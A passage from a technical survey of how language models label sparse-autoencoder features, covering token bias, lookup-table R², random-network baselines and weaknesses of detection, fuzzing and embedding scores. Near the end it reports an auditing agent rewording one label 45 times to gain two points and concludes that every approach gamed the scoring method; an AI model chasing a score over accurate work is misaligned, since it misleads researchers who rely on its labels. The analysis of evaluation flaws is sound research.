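| Missed Context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Incoherent Splitting | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

The experts counted fairly similar numbers of well-explained and noisy features, but they disagreed on what the explainers miss. The first expert counted ten times as many cases of missed context as missed syntax, while the second counted almost five times as many cases of missed syntax as missed context.

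These differences probably come more from the classifier than from the experts. The classifier had two or three training examples of Missed Context and no access to the text of the labels or passages. Its input for each feature was 11 numbers summarising the labels' scores, the agreement between explainers and the activation statistics. Those numbers may help to identify a bad label, but they contain little information about whether the missing pattern is a word ending or a topic.

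Kim and colleagues measured the problem with a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category by hand. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 judged these features again without seeing the experts' answers, and the researcher made the final decision. The team then graded each expert's categories against the reference set by macro-F1. This is the average of the five categories' F1 scores, each the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The experts' own judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the judgments that the classifier had extended to other features scored 0.29, 0.23 and 0.25.

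The large totals are therefore of little use for comparing the two mistakes, and the small hand-checked counts are better evidence. The reference set has 16 features with missed syntax and 11 with missed context, and the experts' own judgments give 13 and 7. These numbers are too small to establish that missed syntax is more common. DECODE also chose which features the experts saw, partly by looking for ambiguous ones, so 16 in 233 is not an estimate of the rate of missed syntax in the SAE.

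These findings are still hard to reconcile with the view that explainers err only by focusing too much on tokens. If that were true, explainers would miss topics and tones but hardly ever a shared word piece or ending, because those are in the highlighted tokens, and the Missed Syntax category would be almost empty. The count in that category may even be too low, since one expert found surface patterns easier to overlook than semantic ones.

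Missed Context includes abstract labels as well as token labels. Suppose a feature fires on words of praise in film reviews. The labels "expressions of approval" and "the word 'stunning'" would both count as Missed Context because they omit the film reviews, but only the second shows surface token bias. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of their 11 cases resemble each of these. Missed Syntax is also mixed, covering both abstract labels on features that detect word pieces and vague labels such as "short substrings", which don't attribute any idea to the feature.

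Both counts probably understate how often a single explainer goes wrong. The experts were supposed to use these categories when a pattern was missing from the three labels' combined phrases. If GPT-4o mini named only the token and Llama supplied the context, the feature could count as well explained. Other failures may be in the noisy category, which covers nearly half of the SAE. A feature that promotes certain words can fire on passages with no visible pattern, and Kim and colleagues accept that such features may need a separate category.

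DECODE also describes a case in which a token label is too broad for a reason unrelated to context. The first expert compared two features and saw that one fired only on "state", while the other seemed to fire on every other word beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". The existence of a separate "state" feature explains this exception more simply than context does. The expert could see this only by comparing the two features, and a reader who saw only the broader one might conclude that it depends on context.

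### Sorting features into semantic and lexical

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) includes a larger hand check, though it tests categories and not the wording of labels. Guo, Wu and Yiu sorted thousands of language-model features by type to find out which best predict brain activity in people listening to stories. They gave GPT-4 the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly, each with five tokens of surrounding context, and GPT-4 wrote a short description and assigned a category. Semantic features respond to tokens that share a meaning, lexical features to their surface form, and syntactic features to their grammatical role. "Prediction" features track how certain the model is about the next token, and "other" covers features without a consistent pattern.

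Two graduate students in computational linguistics then categorised 500 features from layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, 100 from each of GPT-4's categories. The rows below show how the students categorised the features that GPT-4 had labelled semantic, lexical or other.

| GPT-4's category | Semantic | Syntactic | Lexical | Prediction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 82 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Lexical | 5 | 3 | 84 | 1 | 7 |
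| Other | 6 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 62 |

The students relabeled five of the 100 lexical features as semantic, which is the kind of error that surface token bias would produce, and three of the 100 semantic features as lexical. They more often disagreed with GPT-4 about whether there was any pattern. They saw no consistent pattern in nine of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic. They saw a pattern of surface form in ten of the features where GPT-4 had found no pattern, which resembles Missed Syntax in DECODE.

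The difference between five and three is too small to mean much, and the equal group sizes don't reflect how common each type is. According to GPT-4's categories, 41% of the features on this layer are semantic and 11% are lexical. If the students' correction rates hold for the whole layer, about 1.2% of its features are lexical ones that GPT-4 called semantic, and about 0.6% are semantic ones that it called lexical. On layer 4, where 48% are lexical and 12% semantic, the same rates would give 0.4% and 2.4%, respectively. The more common error could therefore differ between layers even if the explainer behaves the same way on both. These estimates are only an illustration, since they rest on eight features and the correction rates may well change with depth.

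Guo and colleagues are also inconsistent about how often the students disagreed with GPT-4. Their text gives 14% overall and 11% for semantic features, which makes GPT-4 look more reliable than the 21% and 18% implied by their full table of results.

Guo and colleagues ran a second check by having Claude 3 Opus categorise 200 of the features with the same prompt. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the two models was 0.87 for semantic features and 0.93 for lexical ones, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 between GPT-4 and the students. The models may have agreed more with each other because they are more consistent than people, or because they make the same mistakes when they read the same prompt. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't rule out a shared blind spot.

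### A verb in *Moby-Dick*

Looking closely at one word can reveal things that a category leaves out. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks whether features could be the basic parts of word meanings. He uses the example of "growing" in the fourth sentence of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself growing grim about the mouth. Four features fire noticeably on this token in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues.

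One of them has the automatic label "words describing physical actions and states involving force or effort". That does not fit "growing grim", so Grindrod looked at the passages that activate the feature most strongly. They include "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared". He suggests that the feature fires on verbs whose subject or object is a body part. The human label from Bricken and colleagues, "Physical/human-body-related verbs", was already closer to this than the automatic one.

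The automatic label is wrong, but not because of surface token bias. It describes an abstract property that fits some of the verbs rather than naming "flexed" or "flared", but it leaves out the grammatical relation that would explain why the verbs occur together. Auditors who only check whether labels are too literal would miss this kind of error.

Grindrod's own reading also has difficulty with the *Moby-Dick* sentence. In his top examples, the body part comes before the verb, so the model has already processed it when the feature fires. Here, "mouth" comes after "growing" and can't have affected the activation. The activation is only about 8% of the feature's maximum, so the feature may be responding weakly to something else. Perhaps it detects verbs that people often use with body parts, whether or not a body part is present. Comparing its activation on "his knees flexed" and "the steel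 flexed" would help distinguish these possibilities.

Another feature on the same word shows how an explainer can describe a feature's input when its output seems simpler. Bricken and colleagues tentatively labelled it "Words predicting me/myself/I ?". The automatic label describes first-person pronouns, actions and adverbs about the passage of time, and lists "wanted", "kickstart" and "period" among the pronouns and actions. But the tokens the feature promotes include "myself", "my" and "me", which supports the human label.

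Grindrod also lists the automatic labels of 25 randomly chosen Gemma Scope features to show how specific features are. Only two of the labels refer to particular words, "working on" and the programming keyword "namespace". Most describe subjects, even on the earliest layer, where the labels include "references to salt in various contexts" and "references to roofs or roofing materials". Features that respond to particular tokens are especially common in early layers, so some of these labels may describe a subject when the feature detects a word. However, Grindrod did not check the labels against the features' activations, and "references to salt" could also be a loose description of the word "salt".

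### Auditors and explainers read the same passages

Checks like these can show that an error exists and roughly how common it is in one SAE. They are much weaker evidence about whether a particular label is right, because the auditor often works from the same evidence as the explainer. In DECODE, Llama wrote its labels from the same 20 activating passages per feature that the experts could see. These passages covered the whole range of activation strengths but, like the explainer prompts described earlier, included none where the feature was inactive.

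DECODE's scores were meant to provide this missing check, since they also test labels against non-activating passages. Of the three experts, one disregarded the scores, one reported that they had little influence, and one consulted them but never changed an initial judgment. The scores might have missed many token labels anyway, because DECODE chose its non-activating passages at random, and such passages would seldom contain the firing token.

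Auditors can also be too literal. One expert read the explainers' labels for feature 10361, which shared the idea of something missing, before reading the passages. The expert then searched the passages for that pattern, found few matches and marked the labels as inadequate. On a second look, the expert saw that the passages did express the idea, in phrases such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same expert reversed two other judgments in a similar way. The two experts who read the passages before the labels did not have this problem.

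Some of this uncertainty would disappear if auditors could write their own test sentences, as one DECODE expert requested. Neuronpedia allows this, and Parkhamchuk and Payne gave the same ability to a language-model agent. One feature fired in passages about video, so the agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate it. The sentences did not activate the feature, and the agent concluded that it responds to recorded evidence.

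## How much token identity alone predicts

Test sentences take time to write, and they cover one feature at a time. A quicker check covers every feature in an SAE and can rule out token labels. It measures how well the current token alone predicts a feature's activations, and it needs only a record of the activations and the tokens they fell on.

### The token lookup predictor

The prediction comes from a lookup table. For each token in the vocabulary, the table holds the feature's average activation over all the places where that token occurs, and it predicts this average at every one of them. The share of variance that the table explains is

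R² = 1 − Σ(aₚ − m(tₚ))² / Σ(aₚ − ā)²

where aₚ is the activation at position p, tₚ is the token there, m(tₚ) is the average activation on that token and ā is the average over all positions. The upper sum is the squared error that remains after looking up the token. The lower sum is the squared error of someone who guesses the overall average everywhere. R² is 1 if the token fixes the activation completely and 0 if knowing the token doesn't help.

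Here is the calculation for two invented features on eight positions. Feature A responds to "stop" everywhere, and feature B responds to it only after "don't" or "won't".

| Text | A: activation | A: prediction | B: activation | B: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "don't stop" | 9 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| "bus stop" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| "won't stop" | 11 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| "full stop" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
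| four uses of "go" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Remaining / total squared error** | 2 / 202 | | 100 / 150 | |
| **R²** | 0.99 | | 0.33 | |

B's R² would be much lower on ordinary text, where few uses of "stop" follow "don't" or "won't". With the proportions used earlier, 40 uses in 1,000, it is about 0.04, which is also the precision of the label "the word 'stop'". The two are roughly equal whenever a rare feature fires with steady strength s on a fraction q of the n occurrences of one token, and nowhere else. The total squared error is then about nqs², and the table removes about n(qs)² of it, which is a fraction q.

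No rule based only on the current token can have a smaller squared error on the same text than this table, so R² is a ceiling for every token label, however many words it lists. If R² is low, no token label fully describes the feature. Some token label could be right when R² is high, but the explainer's label may still name the wrong tokens. Squaring the errors also gives strong activations much more influence than weak ones, so a feature can have a high R² and still fire weakly in many places that the table doesn't predict.

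Small samples inflate R². If a token occurs only once, its average is its own activation, so the table predicts it perfectly. Randomly shuffling a feature's activations over N positions with K distinct tokens would still give an average R² of (K − 1)/(N − 1). For 10,000 positions with 2,500 distinct tokens, that is 0.25 for a feature with no pattern. Computing the averages on one body of text and the errors on another corrects this.

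### Neurons in GPT-2

OpenAI's team used a table like this in 2023 as a baseline for GPT-4's labels. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes a plot that compares three predictors across the layers of GPT-2 XL: the usual label, which GPT-4 wrote from passages; the lookup table itself; and a label that GPT-4 wrote after seeing only the table's top entries.

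The table has an unfair advantage over a label because it holds a separate number for each of about 50,000 tokens. It is fairer to compare the label written from passages with the one written from the table's top entries. If the two predict equally well, the explainer has gained nothing from seeing the words in context. If the label from passages does better, it probably identifies context that the feature actually depends on. Bills and colleagues say they found many of their less trivial neurons through such comparisons, including some that respond to similes.

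The labels' scores were generally low and fell with depth, which left a lot of room for a simpler predictor to compete. Bills and colleagues found labels that scored at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10, on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. These scores are correlations, so the average label there accounted for roughly 2% of the variance. A lookup table's correlation is the square root of its R², so even the table for the "stop" feature, with an R² of 0.04, would have a correlation of 0.2 on ordinary text. The two figures come from different mixtures of text and aren't directly comparable, but they show that a label could score above average while explaining very little of the variance.

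In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the same measure to program-generated labels. They searched five copies of GPT-2, trained from different random starting weights, for neurons that fire on the same inputs in every copy. They counted a neuron as universal if, over 100 million tokens, its average correlation with its best match in the other copies exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in one medium-sized copy passed, and about 4% in a small one.

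To sort these neurons into families, the team wrote several hundred yes-or-no tests. Some concern the token itself, such as whether it contains a digit or is all capitals. Others use spaCy, a program that marks each word's part of speech and grammatical role. For each test, they computed how much the variance of the activations falls once the answer is known:

1 − [(1 − β)σ²(v | y = 0) + βσ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

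Here v is the neuron's activations, y is 1 where the test applies and 0 elsewhere, β is the share of positions where it applies, and σ² is variance. The formula gives R² for a lookup table with two entries. The test needn't concern the current token, so the formula can compare token labels with labels that include context. For the "stop" feature, the test "the token is 'stop'" scores 0.04, and "the token is 'stop' and follows 'don't' or 'won't'" scores 1 if the feature's activation strength is constant.

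The most common family was unigram neurons, which fire almost exactly when the current token is one particular word or part of a word. Most of them are in the first two layers. Several neurons often respond to the same string but treat its forms differently. One might fire when the string is a separate word but not when it is in the middle of a longer one. A label like "the word 'on'" would be slightly wrong for some of these neurons, even though no wider context is involved.

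Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron that fires when the preceding token contains a comma, so they reran the token tests with the answers shifted by one position. They found many more neurons that depend on the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6. The current token predicts little about when these neurons fire, as with the feature described earlier that fires after punctuation marks. Neurons for grammatical properties, such as negation and plurals, were spread throughout the network.

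These results cover only the few neurons that recur across models, so they don't show that most neurons are token-driven. Token detectors may recur more easily than topic detectors because the models share a vocabulary but could each divide up topics differently. Tests for strings are also far easier to write than tests for topics. Gurnee and colleagues tested for topics using the text collection's labels and some hand-labelled topics, and they acknowledge that this left many interpretable neurons uncategorised.

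### SAEs trained on random networks

If many features just detect tokens, an SAE should find such features even in a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A transformer is the type of network behind these models. Besides the trained version of each, they made three random versions and a control:

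- one with the weights from before training began;
- one with every weight redrawn at random, at the same average and spread as in the trained model;
- one with the weights redrawn but the trained embeddings kept (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input);
- the control, which was the trained model with a fresh random embedding at every occurrence of a token.

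They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens, sampled 100 features from each, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the labels. Their main measure was the fuzzing score, reported as AUROC, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above a wrongly marked one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The smallest model showed a clearer gap between the two versions, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The pattern was similar when the SAEs for two of the models were trained on ten times as much text.

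The control suggests why random networks do so well. With random weights, a token still enters the model as the same list of numbers each time, and each layer transforms that list in a fixed way, so the SAE can learn a feature for the token. The control removes this consistency, and the labels stop working even though the later weights are trained. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random layers only preserve the sparse structure of the input or add to it, and their toy models give some support to both ideas.

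Their example features also show how the explainer behaves. In Pythia before training, a layer-12 feature fires most strongly on "trainers" in sentences about tennis coaches, simulation equipment and Asics shoes. Llama's label starts with people who train others, then adds units of measurement and abbreviations. In a model with all its weights redrawn, a layer-20 feature fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label is people or entities with authority over something. In a model with trained embeddings but otherwise random weights, a third feature fires on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Its label is nouns and adjectives in various contexts.

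The labels are based on more passages than these, and some of the others may contain different tokens. But a network with entirely random weights has not learned anything about authority or coaching. Llama gave conceptual labels to what look like token detectors, which is the reverse of surface token bias. Other labels in the same set name the word, as with a feature for "papers", so the explainer does not consistently produce either kind of label.

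### Token distribution entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract features, and looked for a number that would show the difference. They took the passages from which the explainer had written each label and calculated what fraction p(t) of the feature's total activation fell on each token t. The entropy of this distribution is

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight.

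Entropy distinguished the versions that the label scores had not. In the trained models it rose with depth, so features in later layers tended to fire on a wider variety of tokens. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. The control had high entropy throughout.

The difference is clearest for individual features of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In the random versions, features with higher entropy tended to have lower label scores, so the labels worked best for features that fire on one or a few tokens. This relation was weaker in the trained version, and some of its features fire on many different tokens and still have accurate labels. An average score counts these features the same as single-token features.

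Entropy alone can't identify surface token bias, because it is computed only from passages where the feature fires. The "stop" feature has an entropy of 0, the same value it would have if it fired on every "stop". Four simplified cases illustrate how variance explained differs from entropy.

| Feature | Entropy | Variance explained by the token |
|---|---|---|
| Every "stop" | 0 bits | About 1 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0 bits | About 0.04 |
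| Every use of four equally common words beginning with "buff" | 2 bits | About 1 |
| Common words when they appear in idioms | High | Low |

A reader who relied on entropy would accept a token label for the second feature and might look for an abstract idea behind the third. Heap and colleagues don't claim that entropy directly measures abstractness, and they call their analysis preliminary.

They tested only one family of models, one collection of text and one explainer. They observed more complex features in the trained models than in the random ones, but they conclude that a high average label score doesn't establish that an SAE has found such features. The results from random models also don't show what share of a trained model's features are token-driven, since an SAE could find simple features in a random model and quite different ones in a trained one.

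### Reading tokens from the weights

A feature's weights provide another way to estimate that share, without a sample of text. The feature fires when the activations line up with its weights, wᵢ in the SAE formula given earlier. If wᵢ lines up with the embedding of "stop", "stop" will tend to activate the feature, at least in early layers, where the embedding has changed little.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) turns this into a labelling method called WeightLens. The paper applies it to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce what one layer of neurons computes instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. WeightLens multiplies a feature's weights by every token's embedding and keeps the tokens whose results are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the average, depending on the model. It adds the tokens of earlier features that feed strongly into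 this one. Then it runs each candidate token through the model by itself and discards those that don't activate the feature. The description is the list of remaining tokens, with inflected forms of a word merged.

The last step in WeightLens tests a token label directly by checking whether the feature fires on the token alone. The "stop" feature should not fire on an isolated "stop", so WeightLens would give it no token description. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a feature could fire on the isolated word but not on the same word in certain contexts.

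The share of features with at least one surviving token was 58.8% in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The share was high in the early layers of all three models. It fell in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama and partly recovered in later layers, but did not dip in GPT-2. Layer 12 of Gemma had few token-based features, and most features there depended on very specific contexts.

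On token-based features, these lists matched or beat labels that language models had written from passages. Language models were generally better at writing new text that activates the feature when they worked from the lists. The passage-based labels did better on purity, which measures whether the feature fires mainly on text that matches its description. Lower purity means the feature also fires where the listed tokens don't appear, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues take this as a sign that many features depend on context in ways that WeightLens misses. They developed a separate method, CircuitLens, for such features.

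They also found that passage-based labels scored poorly on the features for which WeightLens had no description. Surface token bias would produce this result, because an explainer that names tokens does well on token-driven features and badly on the rest. But the context-dependent features may be harder to describe or have no clear meaning, in which case any explainer would score worse on them.

WeightLens can't be applied directly to SAEs, so its percentages don't carry over to the SAE features that most of this report covers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, analysed SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. To find the tokens each feature recognises, they multiplied its input weights by the token embeddings. To find the tokens it promotes, they multiplied its output direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns final activations into next-token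 scores. A feature passed their test if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens.

In Llama, early features mostly recognise input tokens. The pass rate on the input side was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. On the output side, it started near zero and rose to more than 50% in the last layer. A late feature linked to one word is therefore more likely to promote that word than to detect it. A token label on such a feature might name the right word but get its role wrong, leading a reader to look for the word where the feature fires instead of directly after it.

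In the Gemma models, 24% and 26% of the features passed on the output side, with higher rates in the first and last layers than in the middle. The input-side results were similar, but they are weak evidence about late layers. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and its SAE features have closely aligned input weights and output directions, so the calculation can't easily separate a feature that detects "your" from one that predicts it.

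The pass rates also depend on thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a chosen layer. They call the features that pass "semantic", although the spelling requirement favours different forms of the same word. One of their Gemma examples has "Ex", "EX" and "exh" among its top tokens and seems to reflect spelling, while another has "your" in several languages and seems to reflect meaning. When they switched features off, the score of the predicted output token changed more for passing features than for matched ones in 88% to 100% of pairs. Liu and Deng point out that this test confirms only the output side and isn't the right one for which tokens a feature recognises.

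### The dictionary or the explainer

If an SAE's dictionary (its set of features) consists largely of token detectors, most of its labels should name tokens, and an explainer that writes such labels is correct. Results from unigram neurons, WeightLens and the Llama SAEs, which involve different models and methods, are good evidence that early-layer features are largely token detectors. In middle layers, the dictionary's makeup is a much weaker justification for token labels.

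The same explainer's token labels can therefore be mostly right in one layer and mostly wrong in another. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives token labels to 90% of token-driven features and, mistakenly, to 20% of context-dependent ones. In a layer where 60% of the features are token-driven, about 13% of its token labels will be wrong (0.08 out of 0.62). In a layer where 10% are token-driven, about 67% will be wrong (0.18 out of 0.27). So a count of token labels reveals little unless the features themselves are also measured.

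To settle the question, one would calculate how much variance the token explains (R²) for every feature in an SAE, sort the labels into token labels and abstract ones, and cross-tabulate label type with R². Token labels on features with low R² are surface token bias, and abstract labels on features with high R² are the reverse error, or at least add little to a list of words. Heap and colleagues come closest by plotting each feature's entropy against its label score, but that score measures how well a label works and doesn't record whether it names a token.

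For now, the dictionary probably accounts for most token labels in early layers. It can't explain why Delphi's label for a television feature names "on", or why the labels on "trainers" and "Stark" are too abstract for what the features seem to do.

### Tokens that occur in one context

Even a carefully measured R² can make a context-dependent feature look token-driven. "Angeles" nearly always follows "Los" in English text, so a feature that fires on every "Angeles" and one that fires on it only after "Los" will have almost the same activations. The lookup table will predict both nearly perfectly. Computing the averages on separate text doesn't help, because the two words usually appear together there too.

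Rare tokens cause this problem most often because they are less likely to appear in more than one context. "Croesus" may occur in a sample only in the phrase "rich like Croesus", so the table would attribute to the token an activation that depends on the idiom. Narrow text collections cause the same problem for more common words, such as "theta" in the mathematics solutions described earlier.

The error inflates the share of token-driven features, probably most in large SAEs, whose features fire more rarely. More text helps if it is varied enough to include "theta" as the name of a brain wave or a student society. The "Angeles" case instead requires presenting the word without "Los", as WeightLens does when it runs each token alone.

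## Why common scores let token labels pass

Most labelling pipelines score each label without measuring how much of the feature's activation the token explains, and researchers use these scores to decide which labels to trust. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how SAEs differ between training runs, compared the wording of labels only among features with a detection score above 0.7. A label that names a token and misses the context can easily pass such a threshold, and in some tests it scores almost 100%.

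### How the four main scores work

Simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, correlates the activation a scorer predicts for each token with the actual activation. Researchers usually run it on a mix of the most strongly activating passages and random ones because scoring hundreds of passages per feature this way would be expensive, as Paulo and colleagues explain.

In detection, the scorer sees five unmarked passages at a time and answers 1 or 0 for each. The score is its accuracy, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* defines as

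DSᵢ = (1 / |Cᵢ|) Σ 1{ŷᵢ(c) = yᵢ(c)}

Here Cᵢ is the set of test passages for feature i. The value yᵢ(c) is 1 if the feature fires anywhere in passage c, ŷᵢ(c) is the scorer's answer, and the term in the sum is 1 when the two agree. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages and 20 random non-activating ones per feature. To correct for the unequal numbers, they reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scorer's accuracy on each group.

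Fuzzing tests a label against individual tokens. EleutherAI took 70 activating passages for each feature. In 50 of them, it bracketed the tokens on which the feature fired, and in the remaining 20, it bracketed other tokens chosen at random. The scorer has to decide whether every bracketed token fits the label.

Embedding scoring needs only a small model, not a large language model, to convert the label and each passage into lists of numbers. A program then measures how similar each passage's list is to the label's. The score is the probability that an activating passage is more similar to the label than a non-activating one.

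| Score | What the scorer estimates | Non-activating passages | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation strength at every token | Random | $3,600 |
| Detection | Whether the passage activates the feature | Random | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the bracketed tokens fit the label | None in EleutherAI's 2024 design | $676 |
| Embedding | Similarity between label and passage | Random | $50 |

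The costs are estimates by Paulo and colleagues for 100 passages per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for the first three.

### Random passages rarely contain the token

Suppose "stop" appears 10,000 times in 100 million tokens of text, and a context-dependent feature fires on 1,000 of these uses. The explainer labels it "the word 'stop'". Every activating passage contains "stop", so a scorer that applies the label correctly accepts all of them. It makes a mistake on a non-activating passage only if that passage also contains "stop". For a random passage of 32 tokens, the chance of this is about

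32 × 10,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.0032

or 0.3%. The label's balanced accuracy is therefore (100% + 99.7%) / 2, or about 99.8%, although its precision over all uses of "stop" is only 10%. The two figures differ so much because activating passages get half the weight in balanced accuracy, but make up only about 0.03% of the text.

A label with the right condition on context could gain at most 0.2 points over the token label, and in a small test it would usually gain nothing. With 100 random passages, there is a 73% chance that none contains "stop", and then both labels get the same score. With ten passages, the chance is 97%. Ten is a realistic number, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which measures how much label scores depend on pipeline choices, also uses ten random non-activating sentences per feature.

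The correct label can even score lower than the token label. The scorer can apply the token label just by finding a string, while a condition such as "in encouragement to keep going" requires interpreting the passage. If the scorer misses one activating passage in ten, the correct label's balanced accuracy drops to 95%, nearly five points below the token label's.

Random passages are a better test of labels that name common words, because more of the passages contain the word. If a share h of the non-activating passages contain the token, the balanced accuracy of a token label that fits every activating passage is

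1 − h/2

The table applies this formula to three words, with rounded, illustrative frequencies and the assumption that the feature fires on only a small share of each word's uses.

| Word named in the label | Share of all tokens | Random passages that contain it | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.01% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| "on" | 0.7% | 20% | 90% |
| "the" | 5% | 81% | 60% |

Detection can therefore expose a bad token label for an article such as "the", but hardly ever for an ordinary noun or verb. Even a label naming the preposition "on", like the one Delphi gave the television feature, could score about 90% if every activating passage contained the word.

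Simulation has a similar weakness. In a mix of strongly activating and random passages, nearly every "stop" activates the feature, so a scorer that predicts a high value on each "stop" gets a correlation close to 1. If the feature always fires with the same strength, the correlation over all 100 million tokens would be about 0.32, the square root of the label's precision. EleutherAI describe simulation as biased toward recall for this reason.

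You can check a scoring method by deliberately making a label too broad and seeing whether the score falls. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) includes an "extra labels" test among its sanity checks for scoring methods. Detection with random passages would do badly on this kind of check, because widening a label from "'stop' after 'don't'" to "'stop'" would hardly change the score.

The random networks of Heap and colleagues may have scored so well partly because common scores don't penalize token labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that simple baselines are competitive with fully trained SAEs on four evaluation metrics.

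### Fuzzing can favour the token label

In EleutherAI's version of fuzzing, every passage activates the feature, so the 9,000 uses of "stop" where the feature doesn't activate hardly ever appear. Correctly placed brackets surround "stop" and misplaced ones surround some other word, so a scorer given the label "the word 'stop'" can answer every question correctly without reading the rest of the passage.

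A topic label is much harder for the scorer to use. For example, a feature might fire on certain words in funeral reports and have the label "funerals". Both the correctly and the wrongly bracketed passages are about funerals. If the brackets surround "Tuesday" in one passage and "lowered" in another, the label gives little basis for accepting only one. The scorer might accept both, which would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, even though the label is right about when the feature fires. The token label "lowered" could score higher even if the feature doesn't fire on that word in any other kind of text.

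Paulo and colleagues note that labels identifying the tokens but not the contexts can still score high on fuzzing. They expect such labels to score lower on detection, especially for common tokens, and recommend using both scores. For example, one of their features in Gemma 2 9B fires mostly on phrases such as "is needed" and "is technically correct", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised the bracketed verbs, but 0.43 on detection because it fits many sentences that don't activate the feature. Comparing the scores revealed the problem because linking verbs are so common. A label that identified only a rare word such as "stop" would score high on both.

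Fuzzing also agrees more closely with simulation than the passage-level scores do. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations with simulation of 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection and 0.28 for embedding. Fuzzing and simulation both mainly test whether a label picks out the right tokens, so their agreement is poor evidence that the label describes the right context.

Human ratings provide only limited reassurance. People rated how well 81 labels fitted particular passages, and their ratings correlated more strongly with fuzzing (0.69) than with detection (0.59). But the highest grade on their scale was for labels that describe the activation of the tokens. A rater could give "the word 'stop'" that grade on every activating passage without seeing where the feature does not activate.

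Some newer judging prompts put even more weight on the marked words. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating feature labels, a language model reads labels and marked passages to filter features. Its instructions call the most strongly activating span "the primary evidence" and tell it not to reward labels that describe only the topic of the sentence. They also note that context can change what the marked words mean or do, so a label such as "'stop' in encouragement" could still pass. A correct label for a feature that follows a document's topic would be less likely to pass.

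In practice, fuzzing may not favour token labels as much as this reasoning suggests. EleutherAI found that their scorer was very bad at rejecting wrongly marked passages, even though the false marks were on random tokens, and suspected the task was too hard for the model. A scorer that accepts nearly everything gives all labels a balanced accuracy close to 50%.

Embedding scores can penalise token labels, but they can penalise correct ones too. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "plus" in sentences about construction costs, potato bread and comic books. Its label, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding. The sentences share no subject, so their embeddings were not very similar to the label's, even though the label helped the simulation scorer find the right word.

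### Twenty-seven features, three kinds of label

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of labels for 27 features of the Gemma 2 2B SAE they had audited. Delphi produced the first set from activating passages. Their agent produced the second after running its own tests, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Human interpretability researchers wrote the third using Neuronpedia, where they could test sentences and amplify a feature to see its effect on the model's output. Both automatic methods used Claude Haiku 4.5, which also did the evaluations.

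| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The human labels scored best on only one of the 27 features. They nearly matched the other labels on embedding, so the large gap comes from the two tests in which a language model must apply the label as a rule.

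The agent's behaviour shows the effect of optimising for these scores. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests, then rephrased its label 45 times to try to raise its score by two points, without investigating further. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's because that style scored well. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that every approach they tried gamed the scoring method.

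They also grouped the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The "best" column uses the highest-scoring of each feature's three labels.

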